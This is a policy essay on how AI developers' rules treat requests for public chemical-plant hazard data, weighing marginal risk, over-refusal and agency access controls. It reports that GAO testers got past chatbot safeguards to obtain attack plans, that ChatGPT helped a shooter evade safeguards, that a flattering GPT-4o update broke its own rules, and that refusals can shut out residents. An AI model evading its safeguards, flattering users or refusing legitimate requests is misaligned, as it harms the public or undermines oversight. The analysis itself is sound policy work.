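The rule is less clear about what the model should do when a resident asks how far the gas could travel. The answer is a calculation, and it is also what the resident most needs to know. Whether the answer would "amplify the risk of harm" is the question the Justice Department and its critics argued about in 2000. The rule also doesn't define a strategic insight. A ranking of plants by the number of people nearby looks even more like one, at least to an attacker, but it could also be a reporter's entire story.

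OpenAI gave this rule the highest rank in the Spec, so neither users nor developers who build on its models can override it. If a model treats the distance estimate as hazardous, a county that builds an emergency-planning app on that model cannot turn off the restriction with an instruction. The rule also has no exception for informational or historical questions. Once the answer counts as hazardous, a resident cannot get it by explaining that they live next door, although they can see the full records at a federal reading room by showing proof of address.

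A promise elsewhere in the Spec favours the resident. OpenAI says that people using its consumer products should have "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". That surely includes the name of a gas stored next door and advice on whether to flee or stay inside. OpenAI doesn't explain how to weigh this promise against the rule on hazardous information. Under the Spec, the model should default to inaction when two rules of the highest rank conflict, but it isn't clear that the promise has that rank.

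### When the facts are already public

OpenAI's rule on hazardous information doesn't address whether the information is already public. OpenAI does address prior availability for personal data and for text that users supply, but it treats the two cases in opposite ways.

OpenAI forbids its models to give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is somewhere online. In one example, a user asks for a list of everyone who works at a company, with home addresses and phone numbers, and the model should decline. In OpenAI's sample of a wrong answer, the model offers to combine a professional networking site, guessed email addresses and a city's property map, so OpenAI clearly objects to aggregating personal data from public sources.

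It doesn't object to every list, though. Asked for estate agents in a Texas city, the model should provide names and contact details, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a mistake. A chemical plant is more like the estate agents, because it does business openly and has no private life. (A farm supplier who runs the business from home is somewhere in between.)

When a user pastes text into the conversation, its availability nearly settles whether the model may work with it. The model may translate, summarise, classify or reformat the text even if it could not have produced the same text itself. OpenAI reasons that the added risk is minimal when the user already has the content. EPA and the Justice Department applied the same marginal-risk test to safety systems in 2000. The model may not fill in missing parts, or use a link or title to fetch the rest.

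OpenAI allows the model to translate, analyse and classify text that the user provides. This helps a resident who has a factory's chemical inventory in English and wants it in Spanish, at a time when EPA proposes to stop requiring companies to translate. A request to rank 500 pasted inventories is harder because the ranking would be new, even though every number came from the user. OpenAI doesn't mention ranking.

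The model should also assume that the user has permission to share the text. An official who pasted in restricted results from an offsite consequence analysis might be breaking the 1999 Act, and the model would have no instruction to check.

The answers in this table are inferences from OpenAI's rules, not observations of what its models do.

| Request | Rule that matters most | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
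| Name the gas at the factory and explain what to do in a leak | Neutral facts are allowed | Yes |
| Estimate how far a release could reach | No calculations that amplify the risk of harm | Unclear |
| Translate an inventory that the user has pasted in | Users may have their own text transformed | Yes |
| Rank the state's plants by the number of people nearby | No strategic insights that amplify the risk of harm | Unclear |
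| Find the plant manager's home address | No private information, even if it is online | No |
| Help choose a plant to attack | No help with violence | No |

### The October 2026 revision

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A request to rank chemical plants seems to be such a situation.

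The values in OpenAI's Model Spec don't make the answer obvious, because a ranking of hazardous facilities could foreseeably help both residents and attackers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

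OpenAI also added guidance on using context, such as earlier conversations and stored memories, to work out what a person wants. If that context shows that a user has asked about evacuation routes and a child's school, it is some evidence that the user is a worried neighbour, though anyone can claim to be one.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and found the red lines unchanged and the document as a whole "philosophically and practically similar". The promise of access to safety-critical information appears under the red lines heading. The summaries of the earlier December 2025 and August 2026 updates in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) also mention no change to the rule on hazardous information. The 2025 wording is therefore probably still a good guide to OpenAI's approach, though not necessarily to its exact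 terms.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The older examples on hazardous information have the same weakness, since a model needs little guidance to refuse a recipe for methamphetamine or the steps for building a bomb. An example about a reporter who wants to know which hazardous plants in a state have the most people living nearby would teach a model more.

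OpenAI's published rules don't address these facilities, but the company may have unpublished rules that do. In 2025 it wrote that the public Spec might not include every detail of how it wants its models to behave.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, publishes a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Under the January 2026 version, public availability is one factor among several. Claude should consider how much its help adds beyond what is freely available, how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether the answer gives step-by-step instructions or general information. Claude should also imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across all of them.

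Most people who ask about one factory are presumably neighbours, students and workers. People who ask for a ranking of every plant in a state are probably fewer and more specialised, and the possible harm is greater. The method lets a developer distinguish the two requests, but it requires an estimate of who is asking, and nobody has good figures on that.

Anthropic's constitution forbids Claude to assist an attack on critical infrastructure, such as power grids or water systems, whatever the argument for it. The company's usage policy of September 2025 bans customers from using its products to destroy or disrupt such systems. Both rules concern attacks, so they don't settle how Claude should handle a request for a public list of hazardous facilities.

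Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans content that facilitates terrorism or illegal activity. Google can make exceptions for educational, documentary or scientific reasons, or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm. It might, for example, make one for a newspaper's survey of hazardous facilities near schools.

Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025 as open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Its acceptable use policy for them prohibits violence and terrorism, and separately prohibits using the models to operate critical infrastructure. Like OpenAI's automation rule, the second ban covers putting a model in control of a dangerous system but doesn't cover asking what the system contains.

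### Where a rule takes effect

A developer can apply its rules in several places, including the model itself. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec, so a model may decline a request or leave out part of the answer. In September 2025 the company changed the style of these refusals to what it calls safe completion, which it expected to make answers near a safety boundary more helpful and transparent. For a facility request, the model could describe the one plant near the user's home and explain why it won't rank the others.

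OpenAI's privacy rule and its limits on pasted text restrict what a model may look up as well as what it may write. The company may also take precautions outside the model. It gives developers moderation tools for their own products and monitors how people use its services. It says customers who break or circumvent the rules may lose access, and can appeal if they think OpenAI has made a mistake.

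A model mostly assesses the current conversation, while the company can review an account's use over weeks. The longer record makes it easier to notice someone collecting details about many plants, because a question about a single plant is nearly always innocent. But the pattern doesn't show why they want the details, since a newspaper preparing a series on chemical safety or a teacher whose class is mapping the county would also ask about many plants.

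Most of these controls no longer apply when people run a model themselves. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which it said were for teams that want to run and customise models on their own infrastructure. OpenAI cannot read requests, limit searches or close an account when a model runs on a customer's own computers. The model retains what it learned in training, but customising it can change that too.

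### Fuller help for people OpenAI has approved

In cybersecurity, OpenAI already gives some people more help than others. In August, its *Changelog* (2026) announced two access tiers for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for most defensive work, such as finding weaknesses in software. OpenAI intends both tiers for "explicitly authorized engagements", which presumably means that the system's owner has agreed to the test. In November it added GPT-6 Cyber, a model for investigating software flaws, reproducing them in an authorised test environment and checking the repairs.

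Daybreak resembles FERC's system for engineering details of the power grid in that OpenAI approves a group of users and gives them something it would not give everyone. But Daybreak deals with software flaws rather than details of facilities. A waterworks might use it to test its own control software, but it would be little help to a resident who wants to know what the waterworks stores, or to a fire chief who wants to compare chemical plants.

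OpenAI can also make case-by-case exceptions to its usage policies for specific partners. It considers who the partner is, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Each exception covers only that partner and use, sometimes under written terms. A state emergency agency could plausibly negotiate one, but a family living beside a plant could not. It is unclear how much an exception would change the model's answers, because the usage policies govern customers, while the rule on hazardous information is an instruction to the model.

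### Do the models follow the rules?

A written rule shows what a developer wants, which may differ from what its model does. OpenAI warned when it released the October revision that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) noted. *SpecEval* (2025) found that significant gaps remained between developers' specifications and their models' behavior. It gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, against the company's rules.

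*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow the Spec. An overall score is useful, but it can hide a failure on a narrow subject. If five of 1,000 questions concerned hazardous facilities, a model that got only those five wrong would still score 99.5 percent.

A test for facility requests would have to count both giving an attacker a target and over-refusal, which means turning away a legitimate request that would have done no significant harm. OpenAI also treats over-refusal as a breach of the Spec, as in its example of the estate agents. Even a low rate of over-refusal could affect many people. Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask about a local plant means harm (an invented figure). A model that refuses 2 percent of the rest would turn away about 2,000 legitimate users for every attacker who asks.

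The results would be most informative if the questions came in pairs that differ in one respect. For example, the two questions could ask about one plant and every plant in the state, or ask for the name of a chemical and the distance a release could travel, or be identical except that in one the user gives a reason. Such pairs would show which difference makes a model refuse, which an overall pass rate for "dangerous chemicals" would not show.

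OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", although in the same policies it allows people to use its models for research and evaluation within certain limits. Outside researchers who want to test whether a model will refuse to rank real plants would be wise to get permission first. Using invented plants and quantities would avoid producing a real list of targets, but it couldn't show what a model would do with a search tool and the actual records.

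## Is "it is already public" a good reason for a model to answer?

A developer with no rule about lists of chemical plants could argue that the model may as well provide the facts because they are already public. That argument combines four claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject others.

1. The user could find the information elsewhere.
2. The model therefore adds nothing to the danger.
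3. Lawmakers have already weighed the danger and chosen to publish.
4. Withholding the information would burden residents, journalists and planners.

### What "could find it" leaves out

Suppose a company says on its website which gas it stores, and a state will release any of its 500 chemical inventories to a person who writes in and names the plant. Anyone could find the name of the gas and, by writing 500 letters, work out which plant in the state holds the most of it. Most people who want the name will get it, but hardly anyone will write 500 letters to identify the plant.

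Marginal risk, or the harm that an answer adds, depends on this difference, and a short formula makes that explicit:

marginal risk = A × (g − f) × s × H

A is the number of people a year who want the information for an attack. A share f of them would get it without the model, and a share g would get it with the model. The information has a chance s of leading one of them to carry out an attack that would not otherwise have happened, and H is the harm such an attack would do.

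Suppose there are 10 such people a year and an attack does as much harm as 2,000 average accidents. Suppose also that 95 percent of them would find the name of the gas without the model, all of them would find it with the model, and knowing it leads 1 in 10,000 to attack. The marginal risk is then 10 × 0.05 × 0.0001 × 2,000, or 0.1 average accidents a year. Now suppose that 5 percent would compile the ranking themselves, 90 percent would have it if the model answered, and it leads 1 in 1,000 to attack because the information is new to them. The marginal risk is then 10 × 0.85 × 0.001 × 2,000, or 17 average accidents a year.

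All of these numbers are invented, and two of them are easy to dispute. RAND doubted that attackers look for the best target. If that doubt is right, the ranking may be no more likely than the name to lead to an attack, and its marginal risk falls from 17 to 1.7. If somebody has already posted a similar ranking, so that 85 percent would find it without the model, the marginal risk falls from 17 to 1.

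The formula can also mislead developers. Suppose three companies' models would all produce the ranking. Each company could truthfully say that its refusal would change little, because users would go to the other two, yet together the three are responsible for the whole 17. A developer that counts its competitors' answers as "already available" can justify anything its competitors allow. It seems better to count only sources that nobody can withdraw, which excludes competing services because they could also change their rules. Unfortunately, the sources that remain include any capable open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

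### Six things to do with a public fact

What a model adds also depends on the task.

| Task | Example | What the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Find the name of the gas in a factory's public filing | A few minutes saved |
| Explain | Describe what the gas does to people and whether to stay indoors | Knowledge the filing may not contain |
| Translate | Put the filing into Spanish | Access for someone who could not read it |
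| Combine | Bring the filing, accident reports and news stories together | Hours saved, and perhaps a connection nobody had noticed |
| Compare | Set the factory beside a similar one across the river | A judgement about which is worse |
| Rank | Order every plant in the state by the number of people nearby | A list that may not exist anywhere else |

The claim that the user could get the same thing elsewhere applies only to retrieval. Explanation can matter more for safety than any other task in the table, since the firefighters in West, Texas, needed somebody to tell them that the fertilizer could explode. The argument is also awkward to defend, because if the model added nothing, residents would not be worse off when it refused.

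### Hours instead of weeks

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tested what chatbots can do with already available information. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok produced feasible attack plans, two involving explosives and two the power grid. Each chatbot took less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The prompts triggered safeguards every time, but GAO bypassed them with common techniques.

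According to GAO, the information "wasn't new", but the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The models added a great deal even though the testers could have found everything elsewhere, so the argument's second claim does not follow from its first.

How much the chatbots added is less certain. GAO describes no second team that did the same work without a chatbot, so the figure of weeks or months is an estimate. GAO also notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and its testers may be better at this than a typical attacker. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) points out that GAO's summary does not show how often ordinary users could get the same results. The test also went further than most requests in this dispute, because a ranking of chemical plants would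 be only one part of an attack plan.

Researchers have measured how well models do smaller parts of this work, which analysts call open-source intelligence. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) reports that chatbots achieved F1 scores of up to 0.94 at identifying Twitter posts about cyber threats. (Missed posts and false alarms both lower an F1 score, and 1 is perfect.) *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reports 0.90 for an open model on the same kind of task. Anyone can run such a model on their own computer, where no developer can see the requests.

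The chatbots did much worse at picking out specific names and technical details, which the survey describes as a systematic failure. Both works take these scores from 2024 experiments by Shafee and colleagues, so GAO's test is a better guide to what models can do now. But errors still matter for a long list. If a model misread 5 percent of 500 inventories, 25 entries would be wrong. Imperfect models may therefore be more useful to an attacker, who might need only one correct entry, than to a reporter, who would have to find all 25 errors before publishing a ranking.

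Some attackers do consult chatbots. OpenAI faces several lawsuits over a February 2026 shooting at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) summarises an investigation which found that ChatGPT had helped the attacker avoid OpenAI's safeguards. Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (July 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT the previous summer how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably more dangerous than AI models for now.

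These cases show that some violent people use chatbots, as many people now do. None of the cases involved choosing among hazardous facilities. The hundreds who asked about poisons surely included people with no plan to hurt anyone, and a count of questions cannot show how many intended harm. For facilities, then, there is fairly good evidence that a model saves an attacker time, but no evidence that attackers have used one to choose a plant.

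### A clerk, a search engine and a chatbot

People who make the "already public" argument often add that nobody blames a librarian or a search engine for finding public records. The comparison is fair for single facts, but a chatbot differs from both in ways that matter when someone asks for a long list.

| | Librarian or records clerk | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes for a book on the shelf; up to 45 days for a chemical inventory | Seconds for each search | Seconds for one fact; minutes or hours for a collection |
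| Effort | Explain the request, then read the documents | Choose keywords, open the pages and read them | Write one request and check the answer |
| Anonymity | Somebody usually meets or hears from the reader; a federal reading room may check identification | No name required, though the company may recognise the account or device | Often tied to an account; complete for a model on the user's own computer |
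| Logging | Varies; usually none for browsing the shelves | Search terms and clicks | Often the whole conversation, including any reasons the user gives |

The main difference between a search engine and a language model is who reads the documents. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) explains that a search engine matches keywords and returns a ranked list of pages, while a language model can split a long question into several searches and write one answer from the results. With a search engine, the user still has to open and compare 500 documents.

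This convenience has a drawback for residents, because chatbot users are less likely to click through to the sources or even see what they were. A resident may not notice that a chemical quantity comes from a ten-year-old filing. *Web search in Latin America* also found that language models use less local and diverse news than search engines do. If that holds in the United States, a model could miss the county newspaper that has covered a plant for years.

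On anonymity, a commercial chatbot is in some ways closer to the clerk. Before Congress restricted the offsite consequence analyses in 1999, the FBI feared that people anywhere in the world could search them anonymously for targets. OpenAI, by contrast, monitors use of its services and can withdraw access. *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (Reuters, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears to fixate on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. The company says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell whether that number is high (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026).

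Bean and Kolodny, the two Heritage Foundation fellows who commented on EPA's proposal, list "potential exposure" among the burdens an attacker would otherwise face in gathering such facts. An attacker who uses a chatbot with an account still runs some of that risk. But the risk is greatest when users reveal what they intend, and a request for a list of plants reveals very little.

### What did Congress decide?

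Lawmakers have already weighed the danger of publishing some records, but it is doubtful that they did so for others. Congress came closest to settling the matter for the Toxics Release Inventory, when it ordered a national computer database open to everyone. A model that ranks factories by their reported releases helps people use the database for its intended purpose.

Congress restricted the form of offsite consequence analyses and how people can access them, so a person's legal right to read a paper copy doesn't settle whether an AI model should compile thousands of them. It is less clear whether Congress meant to limit the compiling of chemical inventories. The 1986 Act lets people request inventories for one named plant at a time, but Congress may simply have assumed the records would be on paper.

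Congress also left private citizens free to publish rankings, which favours answering. But the agencies accepted that freedom partly because copying notes by hand would be slow. A model with access to the records could do this quickly, so that reason may no longer hold.

Bean and Kolodny go further and argue that Congress never made the risk management program a public disclosure program, because they read the 1990 law as requiring companies to give their plans only to the government. In 2000, however, EPA and the Justice Department wrote that Congress had told companies to make the plans available to the public.

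They read FOIA as requiring an agency to post a record online only after three requests for it, so they calculate that EPA would need to receive 36,000 requests before it had to post the plans of all 12,000 facilities. They are right that people who are entitled to each record are not automatically entitled to a searchable collection. Their number is less convincing, because one person can request records on many facilities in a single letter, and because FOIA also requires agencies to post released records that they expect people to request again.

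They also report that the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice objected to the 2024 rule while EPA was drafting it, and that EPA largely dismissed their concerns. They see this as a failure to take security seriously. But it is also evidence that the government weighed the danger, since both departments had a chance to make their case before the rule was final.

Nobody in government has clearly weighed the effect of AI. The laws of 1986, 1990 and 1999 were written long before chatbots. After GAO released its results, Senator Maggie Hassan warned that unless Congress acts, an attack planned with AI is "a question of when — not if", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*. One senator's warning proves little about the risk, but it suggests that Congress has not finished deciding. EPA may address the subject sooner, because Bean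 and Kolodny raised language models in their comment and agencies normally answer significant comments in a final rule. An answer would give developers something closer to an official judgement than they have today.

### The case against letting a company decide

Even if lawmakers have not considered AI, it doesn't follow that a private company should decide for them. Voters elect Congress, and in 2000 EPA and the Justice Department published a proposal, held a hearing, replied to comments and gave reasons that a court could review. A developer can change what millions of people learn about the plants near their homes by retraining a model, without notifying or consulting them.

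A chatbot's refusal is also hard to appeal. When an agency denies a FOIA request, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue, as Glen Milner did all the way to the Supreme Court. Chatbot users can reword the question or try another product, but there is no deadline, no official to write to and usually no full explanation. If the model answers but leaves something out without saying so, the user may never know.

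AI companies also have reasons to refuse too often that are unrelated to how dangerous a fact is. Families may sue OpenAI after a shooting, but nobody is likely to sue because a model failed to mention a chlorine tank. A developer's customers may also include chemical manufacturers, who would prefer their neighbours to know less about their plants.

If a model refuses to compile a list of hazardous facilities, a person can still do it with a search engine, a spreadsheet and some patience, or with an open-weight model. The refusal stops the people with the least time and skill, many of whom live near the facilities.

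But withholding information is different from forbidding access to it. A newspaper may decline to print a list of plants, and a librarian may decline to spend a month compiling one, without overruling Congress. The statutes that require the government and companies that store chemicals to disclose certain records don't require a software company to do research. So a developer doesn't need a mandate to decline, at least while people have other practical ways to read the records. Declining becomes harder to defend as more people rely on a few chatbots for nearly everything they read.

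OpenAI already withholds some public facts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) describes restrictions that the company announced on October 30, under which ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks even when other online sources have it. The restrictions apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so they affect historians too. OpenAI is also restricting detailed comparisons of how much harm the attacks did. Of its announced limits, this is the closest to a rule against ranking public facts, although it covers past attacks and not facilities.

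The point about other tools is only partly right, because those tools take effort, which deters some people. The g − f in the formula represents how many. The complaint about appeals is much harder to answer. It matters most when a model refuses to repeat a record that a statute opens to everybody, because the company is then working against a specific public decision, and less when the model declines to create a ranking that no statute entitles anyone to.

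### The disc that libraries had to destroy

The government has sometimes decided that a published collection made information too easy to get. In 1999 the US Geological Survey (USGS) issued a CD-ROM about the sources of large public water supplies. The Government Printing Office sent copies to 335 of the 1,310 federal depository libraries, which keep government publications for the public.

On October 5, 2001, less than a month after the September 11 attacks, USGS asked the Government Printing Office to have depository libraries destroy their copies of a CD-ROM on source water. The office wrote to the libraries a week later. It had the legal power to require this because everything it distributes to them remains federal property, according to its *Statement on Request to Withdraw USGS Source-Water CD-ROM from Depository Libraries* (2002). The office had recalled only 20 of the 230,019 titles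 it had distributed since fiscal 1995, and agencies most often wanted a title back because it was wrong or out of date.

Butch Kinerney, a USGS spokesman, said there were "a thousand legitimate uses for that data" in a wire story that ran in The Badger Herald (2002), a student newspaper. But the agency didn't want to offer it "on a silver platter". Kinerney said that the disc gave the coordinates of the water intake pipes, and that people who could prove a legitimate need would still get the information. A University of Arizona librarian who had to destroy a copy was uncomfortable with taking information away from the public and said the university would consult its lawyers if it happened again.

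USGS objected to the disc because it put the information conveniently in one place, and the agency acted without showing that anyone had misused it. The case against letting a model compile public records is much the same, so the disc is a precedent for it, though not necessarily a good one.

The government withdrew the disc more openly than a model refuses a request. A named official sent the request in writing, the Printing Office published the letter, and USGS replied to a member of the library community who questioned the decision. Librarians knew exactly what was missing from their shelves, but a person who gets an incomplete answer from a chatbot may not know what was left out.

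The request also applied only to the depository copies, so it could not recover any that other people had. A developer faces a similar limit with downloaded models. A model may also have learned a fact from a website that the government has since taken down, so information that was public when somebody collected the training data may no longer be public when a user asks for it.

In May 2002 USGS gave its staff broader instructions in *Interim Guidance On Release of Sensitive Water Related Information* (Blanchard, 2002). Staff were not to give the specific locations of public drinking-water intakes and wells to anyone outside the federal government except partner organisations, whose identity they had to verify. They were to refer everyone else to the local utility or agency in charge of the supply. This was reasonable for most customers, since the utility can tell them about their own water,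 but less helpful to a researcher comparing water supplies across the country. The memo suggested EPA as a possible source for regional or national data.

### Who loses when a model refuses?

A resident who asks about one plant usually has a local alternative as well, but it may not work. The law gives an office 45 days to respond to a request for a chemical inventory, so the answer may come too late for someone with a public hearing next week. About a third of local emergency planning committees are inactive or of unknown status. Every public water supply has an operator whom customers can call, so the USGS approach doesn't fully apply to chemical plants. Bean and Kolodny prefer that residents get information through the local committees, but they don't explain what residents should do where the committee no longer meets.

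People who cannot read English, or who don't know what a chemical name means, lose the most when a model refuses to explain or translate a public record. They may have the record and still be unable to use it. A clerk can hand over the document but may not know the chemistry, and a search engine returns more documents they may not understand.

Reporters, by contrast, can usually find out about one plant by calling somebody, but they need the model to compare many plants. If a reporter has to request 500 inventories separately and spends 15 minutes on each, that takes 125 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work. A large newspaper's data team can do that, but a local newspaper with two reporters probably doesn't have the time, so the story doesn't get written.

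A developer that counts only the users who ask for a ranking therefore understates the loss, because most residents learn about a plant second-hand. One reporter's table might reach 50,000 readers who would never have typed the question.

Officials lose less from a refusal, because they have legal routes to the records for their own state. A state emergency manager can get offsite consequence analyses in electronic form and sort them without a chatbot. The official most likely to need the model's help is a volunteer on a local committee who has the records but no time or training to analyse them. That person could give the inventories to the model, which could analyse them and refuse only to search for more.

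### One plant or five hundred

For a single fact about a named plant, "it is already public" is usually a good reason to answer. If the fact is online, or an office will provide it on request, anyone seriously interested in the plant can get it, so the model adds little risk. The law usually opens the record to everyone, and the other local ways to get the information are poor enough that a refusal does real harm. The exception is a fact from the restricted offsite consequence analyses, such as the official estimate of how far a worst-case release would reach.

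Even if a user could find every piece of a compilation, it doesn't follow that the model adds nothing. GAO's test suggests that putting the pieces together is most of the work. The claim about lawmakers also fails, unless Congress or an agency chose to publish the collection in a form that people can already search and sort, as with the Toxics Release Inventory. Refusing would still burden reporters and researchers, and that may be a good enough reason to answer. A developer that relies on this reason has to argue that the benefit is worth the added risk, not just that the information is public.

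Some requests fall between these two cases, such as a comparison of the four plants in a user's own county. The comparison is a compilation, but its marginal risk is much closer to that of a single fact, because someone could make it by hand in an hour and it would be little help in finding the worst plants in the state.

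## Which of the agencies' access controls could a model policy copy?

A developer that wants its model to answer questions about one plant, but not to rank every plant in a state, has to tell the two requests apart and decide how to handle requests that fall in between. The agencies have tried at least eight ways of doing this. Some restrict the answer, and a model can apply those from the request alone, but others depend on who is asking, which a model usually can't find out.

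### Restricting the answer

In 2000 EPA divided each risk management plan by element, putting the accident history online but not how far a release could reach or how many people lived within that distance. A model could divide the information the same way without knowing anything about the user. It would explain what a plant stores, what the substance does to people and what accidents have happened there, but it wouldn't produce figures for how many people each plant could hurt.

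An agency can withhold a figure by deleting a column from a table, but a model may be able to calculate that figure from the remaining columns. A rule for a model therefore has to cover what it calculates as well as what it looks up, which would also restrict its answer to a parent who asks how far a leak could travel. A member of the local emergency planning committee (LEPC) may simply tell that parent the official distance. Without calculating anything, a model could still explain that the gas can stay dangerous well beyond the fence, give instructions for a leak, and name the committee that has the figure. That answer is worse than the committee's, but it covers most of what the parent needs in an emergency.

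Reducing precision would work poorly as a model policy. The public pipeline map can be off by 500 feet, and chemical inventories give amounts in ranges, so a model could round its answers too. But rounding does little to hide which facilities rank highest. If the inventories of 500 plants use ten ranges, with 50 plants in each, somebody looking for the largest stock can still narrow 500 plants to 50. Rounding also does little harm to residents, who would hardly notice it. However, the pipeline regulator publishes the size of the map's error, so people know how far to trust it, while a model that rounds without saying so just looks wrong. If the model links to its source, readers can also find the original figure there.

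Limits on the area a person can look up work better. EPA's reading rooms ask for proof of address before they show all of an area's plans, while the pipeline map shows anybody one county at a time. A model can't check proof of address, and users can lie about where they live. But it can copy the map's limit by answering fully about one town or county and declining to cover a whole state. Most parents, buyers and local reporters would never notice. The limit gives less protection on a model than on the map, because anyone can ask about a second county, and software can repeat a question faster than a person can click through a map.

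EPA's address checker answers yes or no without giving the plant's name or distance. If a parent asks a model "Is there anything dangerous near this school?", the model should give the same kind of yes when it finds something. When it finds nothing, it should send the parent to the checker instead of saying no, because a parent who gets a no may stop looking. The checker compares an address with every plan on file, so its no is much stronger evidence than a minute of fruitless web searching.

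### Checking the person

The reading rooms' cap of ten distant plants a month works because visitors have to show photo identification, and few people have two identities. A model that sees only one conversation can't count a user's requests over a month. The company behind it can count them across an account, but a user may need only another email address to open a second one. A monthly cap would fall hardest on reporters and researchers, who ask about many plants openly and from one account. People also get caps wrong. EPA's 2026 proposal gave the reading-room limit as ten facilities a year, although the agency's own regulations say ten per calendar month.

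Having to turn up in person made people identify themselves and slowed copying. A chatbot could identify users by requiring verified accounts, but it could not slow copying. EPA's regulations still authorise a central database that the public could read but not copy by electronic or mechanical means. A chatbot's answers could not meet that condition, because users can paste them into a spreadsheet.

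A model can ask users why they want the information, as the energy regulator, FERC, does, and the question feels natural in a conversation. But users can easily make up an answer and, unlike people who sign FERC's agreement, they face no penalty for lying. If the model tells people more when they give a good reason, it mostly helps people who have learned which reasons work.

A harmful stated purpose is much more informative than a harmless one. People sometimes joke or test the model, but claiming to have a harmful plan rarely benefits anyone, whether or not the plan is real. So a developer can sensibly let a stated purpose count against a request much more than in its favour.

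### Sending people to someone else

Agencies often refer people elsewhere instead of answering their questions. The pipeline regulator sends anyone who wants to dig to the 811 service, and EPA sends residents to their Local Emergency Planning Committee. Referrals protect details that need a person's judgement and leave the decision to someone who may know the area and can ask questions.

A model can do this easily, and in one respect better than a website, because it can draft a resident's letter requesting a chemical inventory. It can also give the office's deadline to reply and a second contact, such as the state commission, in case the office doesn't answer.

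It will need the second contact fairly often, because many committees may no longer be active. Models also sometimes give telephone numbers that are outdated or never existed. EPA's online tool would give them a reliable source of numbers if the agency restored it.

### Seven requests under three policies

The table applies three simple policies to seven requests. The first policy is to answer whatever is public, and the second is to refuse the whole subject. The third depends on the form and scale of the request, and combines the limits on elements and area. Under it, the model answers fully about one site or one county, but for anything larger it leaves out details that would let someone compare sites by the harm they could do. The entries follow from the policies and are not test results.

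| Request | Answer whatever is public | Refuse the whole subject | Judge by form and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent asks what a nearby plant stores | Names the chemicals | No answer; the parent writes to an office and waits | Names the chemicals, explains the danger and says what to do in a leak |
| A buyer asks about a pipeline near a house | Describes the line | No answer; the public map is still there | Says whether the map shows a line nearby, how far off it may be and who operates it |
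| A reporter wants a county's accident history | Compiles it | No answer; the reporter files records requests | Compiles it, with a link to each record |
| A planner wants an evacuation summary | Writes it, with any distances it can find or calculate | No answer; the planner writes it alone | Writes it from public records and the planner's own documents, and refers the planner to the state for official distances |
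| A researcher wants a national dataset | Compiles it | No answer; a well-funded team builds it anyway | Compiles names and accidents, but gives only totals for people at risk |
| An anonymous user wants facilities ranked by people at risk | Ranks them | No answer | No ranking; offers totals, or full answers about one county |
| A user who has voiced hostility asks about one site | Answers | No answer | Answers, unless a separate rule on threats applies |

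Answering any question about public information serves the first five people best. But it puts people who live near the plants at the top of the ranking at risk, and nobody can say how large that risk is.

Refusing to discuss the subject at all most hurts the parent and the planner, who have the least time. It keeps the ranking from the sixth user but does little to stop the seventh, who has already picked a site and can drive there even if the model withholds details of what the site contains.

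Judging requests by form and scale would give the first four people nearly everything they asked for. The researcher would lose the site-by-site figures needed to study which communities bear the most risk. The anonymous user may lose out too, since students and campaigners also ask for rankings. A reporter could still get accident histories for a whole state, because those don't show how many people a plant could hurt.

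This policy would allow the seventh request, which may be the most dangerous in the table. The request concerns one site and perhaps one fact, so it passes any test of form or scale. A developer therefore also needs a rule about threats, which the existing bans on helping with violence already provide.

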